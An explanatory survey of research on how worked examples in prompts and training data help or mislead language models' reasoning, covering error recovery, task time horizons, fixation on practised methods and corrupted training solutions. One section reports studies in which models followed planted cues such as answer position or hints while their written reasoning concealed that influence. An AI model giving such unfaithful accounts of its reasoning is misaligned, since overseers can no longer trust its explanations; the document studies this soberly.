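*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) reports that a training method improves models' recovery from misleading early reasoning. In this method, a model practises from the opening parts of failed solutions instead of from the bare question. To test it, the researchers cut wrong solutions to 131 mathematics problems at every tenth of their length and had each model continue 32 times from each cut. The reported improvement makes it more plausible that training helped the Qwen3 thinking models to withstand a history of errors.

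*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often give the correct final answer even when the reasoning before it contains an injected error. The model may have repaired the error, or it may have ignored the written reasoning and solved the problem afresh from the question. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers hid the question, so that the model had to answer from the corrupted reasoning alone. A model that still answers correctly must have repaired the error, whereas one that fails may have been relying on the question. Its written reasoning would then be unfaithful, meaning that it had little to do with the answer.

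### How long a task models can now finish

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the evaluation group METR, defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as how long a human expert would take on tasks that the agent is predicted to complete with 50% probability. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 it was up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

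That is hard to reconcile with the idea that long outputs are bound to fail. Suppose a 27-hour task requires one correct step per minute, or 1,620 steps in total. Without any corrections, a model would need 99.96% accuracy per step to finish half the time, or one error in about 2,300 steps. Either models have become that accurate, or they notice and repair many of their errors. Repair seems likely to be a large part of the explanation, since an agent that writes software can run the program and see it fail. LeCun's formula is correct under its assumptions, but it sets no upper limit on $p$ and doesn't account for repair.

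The 27-hour figure is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the estimates of human working time could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so this one could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The rate at which horizons double hardly changed in that analysis. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

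Even allowing for these doubts, the horizon is far longer than the lengths at which models without thinking lost track of a running sum. But it was measured on tasks whose answers a program can check. Such tasks often give an agent ways to discover its own mistakes, while a long argument about history or ethics gives it few. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, adds that models did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments.

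## When a correct pattern leads to a wrong answer

Valid exemplars can do harm too, although invalid ones often do less than expected. Suppose the worked duck problem comes before this question: "A shop has 30 chairs. It sells 12, then receives 20. How many more does it have than at the start?" Continuing the pattern gives 30 − 12 = 18 and 18 + 20 = 38. The exemplar is correct and both new steps are valid, but 38 is the total number of chairs, and the question asks for the increase, which is 8.

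Such cases are hard to reconcile with premise 3, that text with the shape of worked reasoning is more often valid, because neither the exemplar nor any single line contains a mistake. They are also a practical problem, because checking the exemplars for mistakes won't reveal anything to fix.

### Correct exemplars and useful ones

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, distinguish between an exemplar's correctness and its utility. An exemplar with input $x_i$ and output $y_i$ is correct if $y_i = g(x_i)$, where $g$ is the task's true rule. Its utility is the amount by which it lowers the error rate:

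$$\Delta R_Q(D,i) = R_Q(D \setminus i) - R_Q(D)$$

Here $D$ is the set of exemplars, $D \setminus i$ is the same set without exemplar $i$, and $R_Q$ is the expected error rate on questions of kind $Q$. If a model gets 10% of the questions wrong without the exemplar and 7% with it, the exemplar's utility is 3 percentage points. A negative utility means the exemplar increases the error rate. Unlike correctness, which depends only on the exemplar, utility also depends on the questions and the other exemplars.

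To test this, Qiu and colleagues rewrote the inputs of some exemplars and made sure that the outputs were still right. If $P_0$ is the distribution of ordinary exemplars, $P_1$ the distribution of altered ones and $\rho$ the share altered, the evidence in the prompt is the mixture

$$P_\rho = (1-\rho)\,P_0 + \rho\,P_1$$

With 8 of 32 exemplars altered, the altered fraction $\rho$ is 0.25. A model may give some exemplars more weight than others, so the effect depends on the altered exemplars' total weight, $m$, which can differ from $\rho$. The paper derives that an altered exemplar has negative utility on ordinary questions if errors increase with $m$. This nearly restates the problem, and the paper describes the formula as an explanatory abstraction, not a full account of the mechanism. But the formula also predicts that the same exemplars should help when the questions are altered in the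 same way.

### Negated film reviews

In the sentiment task, each prompt contained 32 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. Qiu and colleagues altered an exemplar by negating it and updating the label. For example, changing "I can say" to "I can't say" at the start of a sentence that calls a film wonderful changes its label from positive to negative. As a control, they replaced the sentences with neutral facts, such as that the sun rises in the east. Every exemplar came with an instruction to judge sentiment.

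The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 100 random selections, with all 32 exemplars of the same kind.

| Model | Ordinary questions, ordinary exemplars | Ordinary questions, negated exemplars | Ordinary questions, neutral facts | Negated questions, no exemplars | Negated questions, ordinary exemplars | Negated questions, negated exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 100.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 | 93.6 | 48.0 | 88.7 |
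| Llama 2, 70B | 100.0 | 87.6 | 99.0 | 79.1 | 45.3 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 98.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 | 93.6 | 62.6 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 79.1 | 37.3 | 99.2 |
| Gemma 4, 2B | 99.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 | 52.7 | 46.1 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 100.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 | 84.5 | 46.1 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 91.8 | 96.7 | 99.8 |

On ordinary questions, negated exemplars did much more damage than neutral facts, especially in small models. This is probably because the negated exemplars also fit the rule "find the sentiment word and answer the opposite", which gives wrong answers for ordinary sentences. Losing track of the task would not alone explain the difference. A few ordinary exemplars prevented most of the damage. With half the exemplars negated, the 7B Llama 2 model still scored 95.0%, and with three quarters negated it scored 80.3%.

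Negated exemplars seem to have little effect on large models when the questions are ordinary, but ordinary exemplars can hurt them on negated questions. Qwen2.5-32B got 79.1% of the negated questions right with no exemplars and only 37.3% with ordinary ones, which is worse than chance. Of the 15 models tested, 11 did worse on negated questions with correct, ordinary exemplars than with none, a result the paper reports only in an appendix. Either kind of exemplar can therefore mislead a model when the questions are of the other kind.

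The prediction that matching exemplars would help mostly held. Eleven models did better on negated questions with negated exemplars than with ordinary ones. But the smallest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models did worse, and the Qwen model fell to 15.8%. The account doesn't explain why matching exemplars would lead these models to give the opposite of the correct answer.

The position of the altered exemplars also mattered, but its effect varied by model. When 28 of the 32 exemplars were negated, the 7B Llama 2 model did worst with the negated ones last, right before the question, while the 8B Llama 3.1 model did worst with them first.

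### Distracting facts in logic and arithmetic

Qiu and colleagues tested ProverQA, a set of logic problems that a symbolic prover generated and checked. They added irrelevant facts to the exemplars' premises and shuffled them, but kept the reasoning and answers the same. For example, if one premise was that Alice is a famous musician, they might add that Bob is one too. Each prompt had eight exemplars. The changes made almost no difference on the easy problems. The table shows accuracy on the hard ones.

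| Model | No exemplars | Ordinary exemplars | All exemplars altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 53.0% | 57.8% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 58.3% | 75.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 56.5% | 74.5% | 67.6% |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 82.0% | 87.1% | 86.6% |

The word "hurt" in the paper's title is too strong for most of these results. Nine of the 12 models still did better with the altered exemplars than with none, so the exemplars had become less helpful, not harmful. Of the other three models, only the 8B Llama had gained anything from the ordinary exemplars. The most recent large models hardly reacted. (Qwen3.5 ran with its thinking mode off, so its scores don't show how it would do when it reasons at length.)

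Qiu and colleagues altered word problems by adding irrelevant numbers. For example, a problem about adding 7 marbles to 4 now also mentions that they weigh 50 kg at first and 100 kg in the end. They tested only Llama 2 on these problems, with 16 exemplars. On the complex problems, altering all the exemplars lowered the 7B model's score from 50.5% to 28.2% but didn't make the 13B and 70B models worse. On the simple problems, the 7B model lost 9.4 points, the 70B model lost 6.4, and the 13B model lost none. This is weak evidence that model size has an effect.

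These exemplars might still help when the questions also contain distractions, since each one shows a solver ignoring irrelevant information, but the matched test covered only sentiment.

### Fixation on a practised method

Psychologists have long studied a similar problem in people. *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving* (2023) traces the research to a 1942 experiment by Luchins, in which people solved 11 problems about measuring out water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, for example, you can get 100 by filling the largest, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems like this, people had to measure 20 with jars of 23, 49 and 3. The practised method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but 23 − 3 is shorter. People who had practised the long method tended to keep using it. This is called the Einstellung effect, or a mental set.

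*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) adapts a later version of this experiment for three language models. Six complex problems, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, require adding up one side and subtracting the number on the other. Six shortcut problems, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, can be solved by cancelling the number that appears on both sides. The models attempted one kind of problem either after seeing examples of the other kind or without those examples.

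When the models wrote out their reasoning, the examples raised accuracy or left it unchanged, and correct solutions took three steps in every condition. Haq and colleagues interpret the three steps as a sign of a mental set, but a mental set comes from practice, and the models took just as many steps without the examples. The study is also too small to show much, and its printed answer key gives 15 for both 9 + 7 + 6 = ? + 6 and 14 + 5 + 3 = ? + 3, when the right answers are 16 and 19. If the program graded with that key, a perfect solver would score only four out of six on the shortcut problems, which is also the highest score any model got.

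A better test uses problems where the practised method gives a wrong answer, not just a slow one. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of American high-school competition problems. Twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote two variants of each problem. The original method still solves the simple variant, but the hard variant needs a different method even though it looks nearly the same as the original problem.

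In one original problem, ten people sit round a table and three are picked at random. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 10/120 = 1/12. In the hard variant, the three give presentations in a specific order, and the task is to find the probability that the first presenter sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still sit consecutively, but the second presenter must also be in the middle, so the answer is 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36. In some attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12. Its prompt contained no worked example, so the fixation came from training.

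Huang and colleagues then put the original problem and its correct solution in the prompt as the only exemplar. This helped nearly all 18 models on the simple variants. On the hard variants, it corrected some answers and spoiled others. Large proprietary models solved 24–40% of the problems they had failed without the exemplar, but the number of answers it spoiled equaled 18–40% of those earlier failures. For most models, the net gain was below 5 points.

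Part of this turnover is probably chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the table problem in half of 20 attempts with the same prompt, so a rerun alone would have changed some answers. The models also date from 2024. Still, a correct solution to a nearly identical problem should be one of the most useful examples a prompt can include, and its average effect was close to zero.

### Long solutions to similar problems

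Reasoning models can do worse than that. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five of them on questions from AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The prompts included worked examples with long reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. For each question, a program picked the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 solved ones.

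Accuracy fell for every model on both tests. On AIME, one exemplar lowered it by roughly 6–16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, the losses were 1–5% with one exemplar and 4–8% with three. Two of the models had learned to reason from R1's own solutions, so the exemplars' style must have been familiar to them.

Length may explain part of the decline. The R1 solutions for AIME averaged about 6,900 tokens, including the final answer, so three of them take up more than 20,000 tokens. The total limit was 32,000, which leaves perhaps 11,000 for the model's reasoning. Wang and colleagues used only one exemplar per question in their later experiments, partly because they worried that long contexts cause confusion. Testing the model with an equally long but unrelated text in the prompt would have shown how much of the decline was due to length.

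They attribute the losses to two kinds of mistake. In one, the model treats a similar question as the same question and copies steps from the exemplar. In their main example, both problems mention the digits 1–8. The exemplar uses them to build two four-digit numbers that are as close together as possible, splitting the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The new problem is about eight-digit numbers that are divisible by 22. The model copied the split and concluded that the digits in the odd positions and those in the even positions each add up to 18.

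Wang and colleagues present this as a wrong conclusion, but it is true if the number uses each digit once:

1. A number is divisible by 11 if the sum of its odd-position digits minus the sum of its even-position digits is a multiple of 11.
2. The eight digits add up to 36, so this difference must be an even number. That leaves 0, 22 and −22.
3. A difference of 22 would require sums of 29 and 7, but four different digits add up to at least 10. The difference is therefore 0, and both sums are 18.

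So the model copied a true statement without a reason for it. It left out that the last digit must be even, because 22 is also a multiple of 2. There are 2,304 such numbers, and a solver who forgets this condition would count 4,608. The copied step is correct but not valid, and a checker that tests only whether each statement is true would accept it.

The other kind of mistake is failing to adapt the exemplar's method. In one exemplar, certain people may not sit next to each other, and the solution lists all the forbidden pairs. In the new problem, nobody in a row of 16 chairs may have neighbours on both sides, so no three adjacent chairs may all be filled. The model kept the exemplar's focus on pairs and forbade any two people from sitting next to each other. With eight people, the correct rule allows 2,907 sets of chairs and the wrong one allows 9.

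### Extracting an insight and then solving

Wang and colleagues first tried a simple fix, which was to let the model reason with the exemplar in its prompt and then have a program remove the exemplar before the model answered. This worked better than leaving the exemplar in but worse than never showing it, presumably because the model had already copied from it while reasoning.

Their full method, Insight-to-Solve, keeps the exemplar's solution out of the reasoning as well:

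1. The model compares the two questions and describes where they agree and differ.
2. It reads the exemplar's solution and extracts the ideas that should carry over, without trying to solve the new problem.
3. It solves the new problem with these notes, but without the exemplar's solution.

An extended version adds as many as three rounds in which the model suggests a correction to its reasoning, reviews the suggestion and revises. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025, averaged over five runs. The votes use no exemplars and take the most common answer from 3 or 32 independent attempts. Wang and colleagues consider these roughly comparable in effort to the basic and extended methods, respectively.

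| Model | Direct | Insight-to-Solve | Vote of 3 | Extended version | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0% | 48.0% | 46.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0% | 54.0% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0% | 41.3% | 39.3% | 42.7% | 44.7% |

The method clearly removes the harm, since every model now does better than with no exemplar. It's less clear that the exemplars contribute much. The basic method beats a vote of 3 by 1.3 to 2.7 points on AIME, where a single problem is worth 3.3 points, and by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on GPQA. The extended version does slightly worse than a vote of 32. The largest reported gain was GPT-4.1's rise from 34% to 48% on AIME.

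### When the pattern conflicts with the picture

A repeated pattern can also override evidence about the specific case. *Pattern over Pixels* (Nguyen, Chaparro and Mastropaolo, 2026) tested this by having models reconstruct part of a web page from a screenshot. The researchers took 30 real pages with repeated elements, such as cards or menu items, and changed the size of one element to 80%, 90%, 110% or 120%. The prompt contained the screenshot and the page's code, with the changed value blanked out and all its neighbours set to 100%. These neighbours act rather like worked examples, since each is correct and they all agree.

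The five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, answered 100% for 69.8% of the cards and 80.2% of the text elements. They gave the right value for 21.2% of the cards and 7.9% of the text elements. Codex-5.3 got 68.6% of the cards right, far more than the others, but 13.9% of the text elements. The models followed the pattern more often when the change was small or the screenshot had distracting blocks on it. The prompt may also have encouraged this by describing the goal as recreating the named group of elements, for example "the four stacked information cards".

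In some cases the model described the difference but followed the pattern anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated one card's width at about 118%, noted that this rounds to 120%, and then settled on 100% to fit the others. Nguyen and colleagues had another model classify the 237 pattern-following answers that came with an explanation. In 59.1% of them, the explanation described the element as looking the same as its neighbours, so the usual failure was missing the difference altogether. Another 26.2% referred only to the code, and 14.8% mentioned the difference but still followed the pattern. For Claude Opus 4.6, that last share was 45.5%, but this is only 10 of 22 answers. Only about 6% of the three models' pattern-following answers came with an explanation, and the rest may have a different mix of causes.

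Responses with longer reasoning showed less of this bias. ChatGPT-5.3 wrote no reasoning in 56% of its responses, and 93.2% of those followed the pattern. The share was 40.8% with around 64 tokens of reasoning and 39.7% with around 149. But only 21.3% of the answers with reasoning were right, so many of those that avoided the pattern were still wrong. For Codex-5.3, the bias fell from 78.1% in the responses with the least reasoning to 39.3% in those with the most. These are correlations, because the models set the length of their own reasoning. A model might reason longer when the odd element is easy to see, and the lower bias would then be due to the easier picture rather than the reasoning.

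### Fluent reasons for a biased answer

A model's written reasoning may not reveal that a pattern influenced its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer was always "(A)". Each example was still correct, but together they also fit the rule "choose the first option". According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern, and their reasoning never mentioned it. When the pattern led them to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

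These models are obsolete, but the experiment still matters for premise 3. The text still looked like worked reasoning, but that didn't protect against error, because the model was arguing towards an answer suggested by its position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a later case where this is visible inside the network. Given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer is 4, the model worked backwards from the hint to an intermediate value of 0.8 that would produce it, although its written steps ran forwards as usual.

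Reasoning models' responses acknowledge such influences more often than those of other models. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) gave models easy examples in which a black square marked the correct option, then put a square next to a possibly wrong option in the real question. Among cases where the model switched to the marked option, they counted how often its response acknowledged the square's influence. The rate was 25% for DeepSeek-R1, 17% for a Qwen reasoning model and 35% for a Gemini one. The highest rate for a model without reasoning training was 3%. In one response, the Gemini model chose the marked option "even though my calculation shows (A) is correct".

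Following the square is reasonable, since it marked the right answer in every exemplar. The problem is that most responses give an ordinary argument about the subject and don't mention the square. Chua and Evans suggest that training is partly responsible. When they had GPT-4o score responses as a reward model, it gave higher scores to those that hid the influence. R1's training mainly rewarded correct final answers, so it did less to encourage hiding the influence.

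*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) reports that reasoning models rarely mentioned the influence of a subtler pattern, the answer order in Turpin and colleagues' task. The paper also tests models that take images, using 25 examples with or without a misleading pattern. The biased examples made reasoning models rely more on the pattern, but didn't make them mention it more. Some responses reasoned correctly towards the right answer and then abruptly gave the other one, which is easier for a reader to catch than a smooth argument for the wrong answer.

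All of these tests planted a cue in the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without one. They found unfaithful reasoning in up to 13% of cases for models in commercial use, but in only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with thinking. They attribute it to the models' biases towards answering yes or no. Unfaithful reasoning therefore seems to be rare in reasoning models on ordinary questions and much more common when the prompt contains a pattern that suggests a wrong answer.

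### What has to match

A pattern helps only when the exemplar and the problem share the conditions that make the method work. In the duck problem, the condition is that the question asks for a total, and in the seating problem, it is that the order of the three people doesn't matter. Vocabulary and numbers matter much less, as the exemplars with Greek letters showed.

A worked example that closely resembles a new problem can be a disadvantage, because the resemblance hides a difference in the conditions. When Huang and colleagues used their hard variants as search queries, a standard measure of text similarity nearly always ranked the original problem first. Software that chooses worked examples by similarity would therefore tend to pick the original solution, whose method doesn't work on the variant.

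Together, the exemplars also have to rule out easier rules that would otherwise give the same answers. Varying the position of the correct option rules out "choose the first option", and mixing negated and non-negated reviews rules out both "follow the sentiment word" and "reverse it".

A worked solution usually shows how to apply a method but not when the method applies. One remedy would be to state the condition in the example, for instance "order doesn't matter here, so count sets of people". Zhou and colleagues did something similar by explaining the reason for every carry in their addition examples.

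## What worked examples add for models trained to reason

In 2022, text-davinci-002 solved about three times as many GSM8K problems when the exemplars in its prompt showed worked steps as when they gave only answers. Developers have since trained models on large numbers of worked solutions, and current models write out their steps even when the prompt shows none. If training already teaches them to do this, worked exemplars may add little.

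### Exemplars that mostly helped the grader

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Xiang Cheng and colleagues tested this on GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark. They used open models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families. All could follow instructions, but none was a reasoning model. Every prompt, with or without worked examples, included instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

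Worked examples raised scores on GSM8K when standard software graded the responses. But the software took the last number in a response as the answer, and sometimes the model had boxed a different number as its answer. In one case the model boxed the correct answer, 6, and the software recorded 12. When Cheng and colleagues made the software read the boxed number instead, the zero-shot scores rose above the few-shot ones. That first comparison was biased against the few-shot prompts because only the zero-shot scores were corrected, but later experiments applied the correction to every prompt.

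They also masked parts of the exemplars with "xxx", in three stages and still with the original grading:

1. They masked the question.
2. They masked the question and the working, but kept the closing phrase "So the answer is".
3. They masked everything, including the closing phrase.

Scores fell at each stage, and with everything masked they returned to the uncorrected zero-shot level. Keeping only the closing phrase still gave higher scores than masking everything, although the phrase contains no reasoning. This is good evidence that the exemplars helped by showing the model how to end its response. It is unclear whether they also improved the reasoning. Scores fell when the working was masked, but this grading also rewards putting the answer last, so the model may have reasoned worse or just put its answer last less often.

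The experiments with corrected grading address this better. Cheng and colleagues tested seven methods of choosing eight exemplars for each question, such as by similarity, diversity or number of steps. Accuracy was usually about the same as zero-shot or lower, and any gains on GSM8K were around 0.2 points. Exemplars with solutions from stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, worked better than ordinary ones but seldom beat a prompt with no exemplars.

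Worked examples clearly helped three weaker models: Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, and the older Llama 2 and first Qwen, each with 7 billion. They didn't help Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, which is much smaller than either of the older models. So size alone can't explain the difference, and newer training methods are the most likely reason.

Replacing half the words in each exemplar solution with "XXX", or shuffling all its words, also left the larger Qwen2.5 models' accuracy about the same in most settings. Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore exemplars.

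Their own data, however, suggest that the exemplars influenced the reasoning without making it more accurate. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights made 183 mistakes without exemplars and 182 with eight. Only 91 of these were on the same problems, so the exemplars fixed 92 mistakes and introduced 91 new ones. Random sampling can't explain the changes, since the model always picked the most probable token.

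Cheng and colleagues also plotted the attention in Qwen2.5-7B and found that little of it went to the exemplars. This is weak evidence because the plots show either a single head or the average over a whole layer. Todd and colleagues needed only 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads to build a vector that encoded a task, and averaging over a layer could easily obscure what so few heads attend to.

### What the developers advise

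Developers of reasoning models have often advised against starting with examples. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 recommends describing the problem directly and specifying the output format, because few-shot prompting lowered the model's performance. Wang, Liang and colleagues also found that performance dropped when they gave reasoning models R1's solutions to similar problems.

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for o3 and o4-mini, recommends trying a prompt without examples first and adding a few if the output has complex requirements. The examples should match the instructions very closely, since discrepancies may produce poor results. The guide also advises against asking these models to think step by step, which is unnecessary and can sometimes hinder them. The models are now old, but OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, which suggests GPT-5.5 as a default, still says that reasoning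 models might need different prompts from other models.

Google's *Thinking prompting guide* recommends starting with a simple prompt and general instructions, then looking at the model's first thoughts. Google Cloud's general advice on examples is to experiment with how many to include.

Anthropic is more favourable to examples. In its current guide, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, it says that worked examples shape how Claude thinks about similar problems. It recommends including the problem, the method to apply and the expected answer. But it says that a general instruction such as "think thoroughly" often leads to better reasoning than a step-by-step plan written by a person.

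Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) explains that the company's first recommendation for tool use used to be giving examples, but that it now recommends designing the tool so that its use is clear, because examples limit what the newest models try. For instance, a to-do list can offer the statuses "pending", "in progress" and "completed", which indicate how to use it.

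The same article reports that Anthropic removed over 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its programming tool, for models such as Claude Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. The deleted text included rules and repeated instructions, so the result doesn't show how much the examples contributed.

Most advice for reasoning models is to state the task and to use examples mainly when the output has to look a certain way. The main exception is Anthropic's claim that examples also shape a model's thinking.

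### Training on damaged solutions

If models now learn to reason in steps from training, the experiments on damaged exemplars should be repeated with damaged training data. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model, on 17,000 long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. A method that updates fewer than 5% as many weights worked about as well, which suggests that the model was learning how to use its knowledge more than it was gaining new knowledge.

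They then took 4,618 correct solutions by another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, damaged them in various ways, and trained a fresh copy of the model on each version. For the wrong-answer test, they instead used 4,618 solutions that had ended on a wrong answer. The table gives the average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. The last column shows what share of the gain from training on undamaged solutions each version retained.

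| Training solutions | Accuracy | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% | 0% |
| Undamaged | 66.3% | 100% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% | 67% |
| No sentences with words like "wait" | 63.0% | 66% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2% | 78% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% | 55% |
| All digits random | 2.7% | None |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% | 5% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | None |
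| All thinking steps deleted | 49.5% | None |
| All steps taken from other solutions | 44.5% | None |

Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and that the content of individual steps has very little effect. The prompts about Leah's chocolates produced much the same ranking, since those with bad logic kept 73% of the gain and disordered ones kept much less. The models also copied the disorder in a similar way. After training on shuffled solutions, over 92% of responses began with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", though there was nothing yet to reconsider. After training on steps from other solutions, some responses had a "Case 2" but no "Case 1".

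"Minimal impact" is too strong, though. Solutions with wrong answers lost a third of the gain, and random digits throughout made the model almost useless. A simple calculation may explain why 70% was tolerable and 100% was not. If a share $c$ of the digits is random, the correct digit still appears with probability

$$1 - c + \frac{c}{10}$$

At $c = 0.7$, the correct digit has a probability of 0.37 and each of the other nine has 0.07, so the correct digit is still the best prediction. At $c = 1$, all ten digits have a probability of 0.1, and the model can no longer learn to predict the correct one. The calculation ignores how random digits affect later steps, but it fits what Zhou and colleagues saw in addition prompts, where a few wrong digits did little harm but errors in every step ruined the result.

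The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and removing half of the sentences with words like "wait" gave a higher average (65.9%) than removing a fifth of them (62.3%). The losses from the worst structural damage are too large to be due to chance. Using steps from other solutions also changes the subject, so a step about combinatorics may appear in a geometry problem. Shuffling tests the effect of order more cleanly because it keeps every step.

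The experiment covers only models trained to imitate a reasoning model's output, whereas developers usually make reasoning models with reinforcement learning. But it shows that a model can learn the bias from training data, as it does from a prompt, and then show that bias when prompted without exemplars.

### Two operations on strings of letters

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that chain of thought reproduces patterns from training data and becomes fragile when a question differs even moderately from those patterns. Nobody outside the companies that build large models knows exactly what those models were trained on, so the researchers trained their own from scratch, with 62,000 to 3 billion weights, on an artificial task.

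The task has two operations on short strings of letters. *Rotate* moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. *Shift* moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. A problem names two operations, and the model writes the string after the first and then the final string. On combinations from the training data, the models were always right. On new combinations they almost never got the whole solution right:

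| Trained on | Tested on | Correct first step | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| Shift–rotate | Rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, a shift at the start had always been followed by a rotation in training. Zhao and colleagues say the models answered wrongly because they used the most similar combination they had seen. Given ABCD, a model doing this would correctly write BCDA, then write OPQN instead of CDAB.

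The last two rows are an unusually clear case of a right answer from wrong working. Rotating ABCD and then shifting it gives NOPQ, then OPQN. Shifting first gives BCDA, then OPQN. Both orders give the same final answer, so a model that uses the familiar order gets the answer right but the intermediate step wrong.

The models also failed on strings one letter longer or shorter than the four-letter strings in training, because they added or dropped letters to produce four. Changing the format of the question lowered accuracy too. Inserting a meaningless token lowered it the most, and changes to the letters or the names of the operations lowered it more than changes to the rest of the prompt.

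The paper supports its argument with a theorem:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

$R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected loss (a measure of error) on new questions, $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples, and $B$ is the largest possible loss. $\Delta$ measures how different the two kinds of question are, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. By the theorem, the inequality holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

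This is only an upper bound on the loss. Once $\Delta$ is above one half, the bound is higher than $B$, so it doesn't rule out any result. The theorem therefore can't show that models must fail on unfamiliar questions, and that claim depends on the experiments.

The narrow training data is probably a bigger reason than the models' small size to doubt that these results apply to large models. The results were similar from 62,000 weights to 3 billion, and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and Qwen3 with 14 billion followed the same trends. But seeing three combinations of two operations does little to teach a model that any operation can follow any other. Hahn and Goyal's small networks, which trained on much more varied text, could combine functions that had never appeared together. Llama 3 and Qwen3 had broad training, but their fine-tuning for this task was just as narrow.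 Before fine-tuning, they answered at random, presumably because the prompt named the operations without defining them.

The failure also disappeared quickly when the team fine-tuned a model on a mixture in which about 0.015% of the data showed the missing kind of combination. This could mean that the model needs to see every pattern, or that it already had nearly everything it needed.

The wider claim is hard to test on commercial models, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, because their training data is unknown and nobody can measure how far a question lies from it. Without an independent measure, one could call any question a model solves "near" and any it fails "far". The experiments show convincingly that training can produce fluent steps that don't generalise, but not how often this happens in models with broad training.

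### Content beyond length

Long solutions might also help a reasoning model simply because more tokens give it more computation before it answers, in which case the structure and content of the steps would matter little. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) tested this with 25 models. Each model solved the same problem many times, and the researchers looked for pairs of solutions that followed the same plan but where one was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. Another language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden.

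In matched comparisons of 13 independently trained reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the longer solution was right 0.5 percentage points less often, which is practically no difference. For DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, the longer solution was right 1.9 points more often. Without matching, length appears to reduce accuracy, because a model tends to write more when it has trouble solving a problem.

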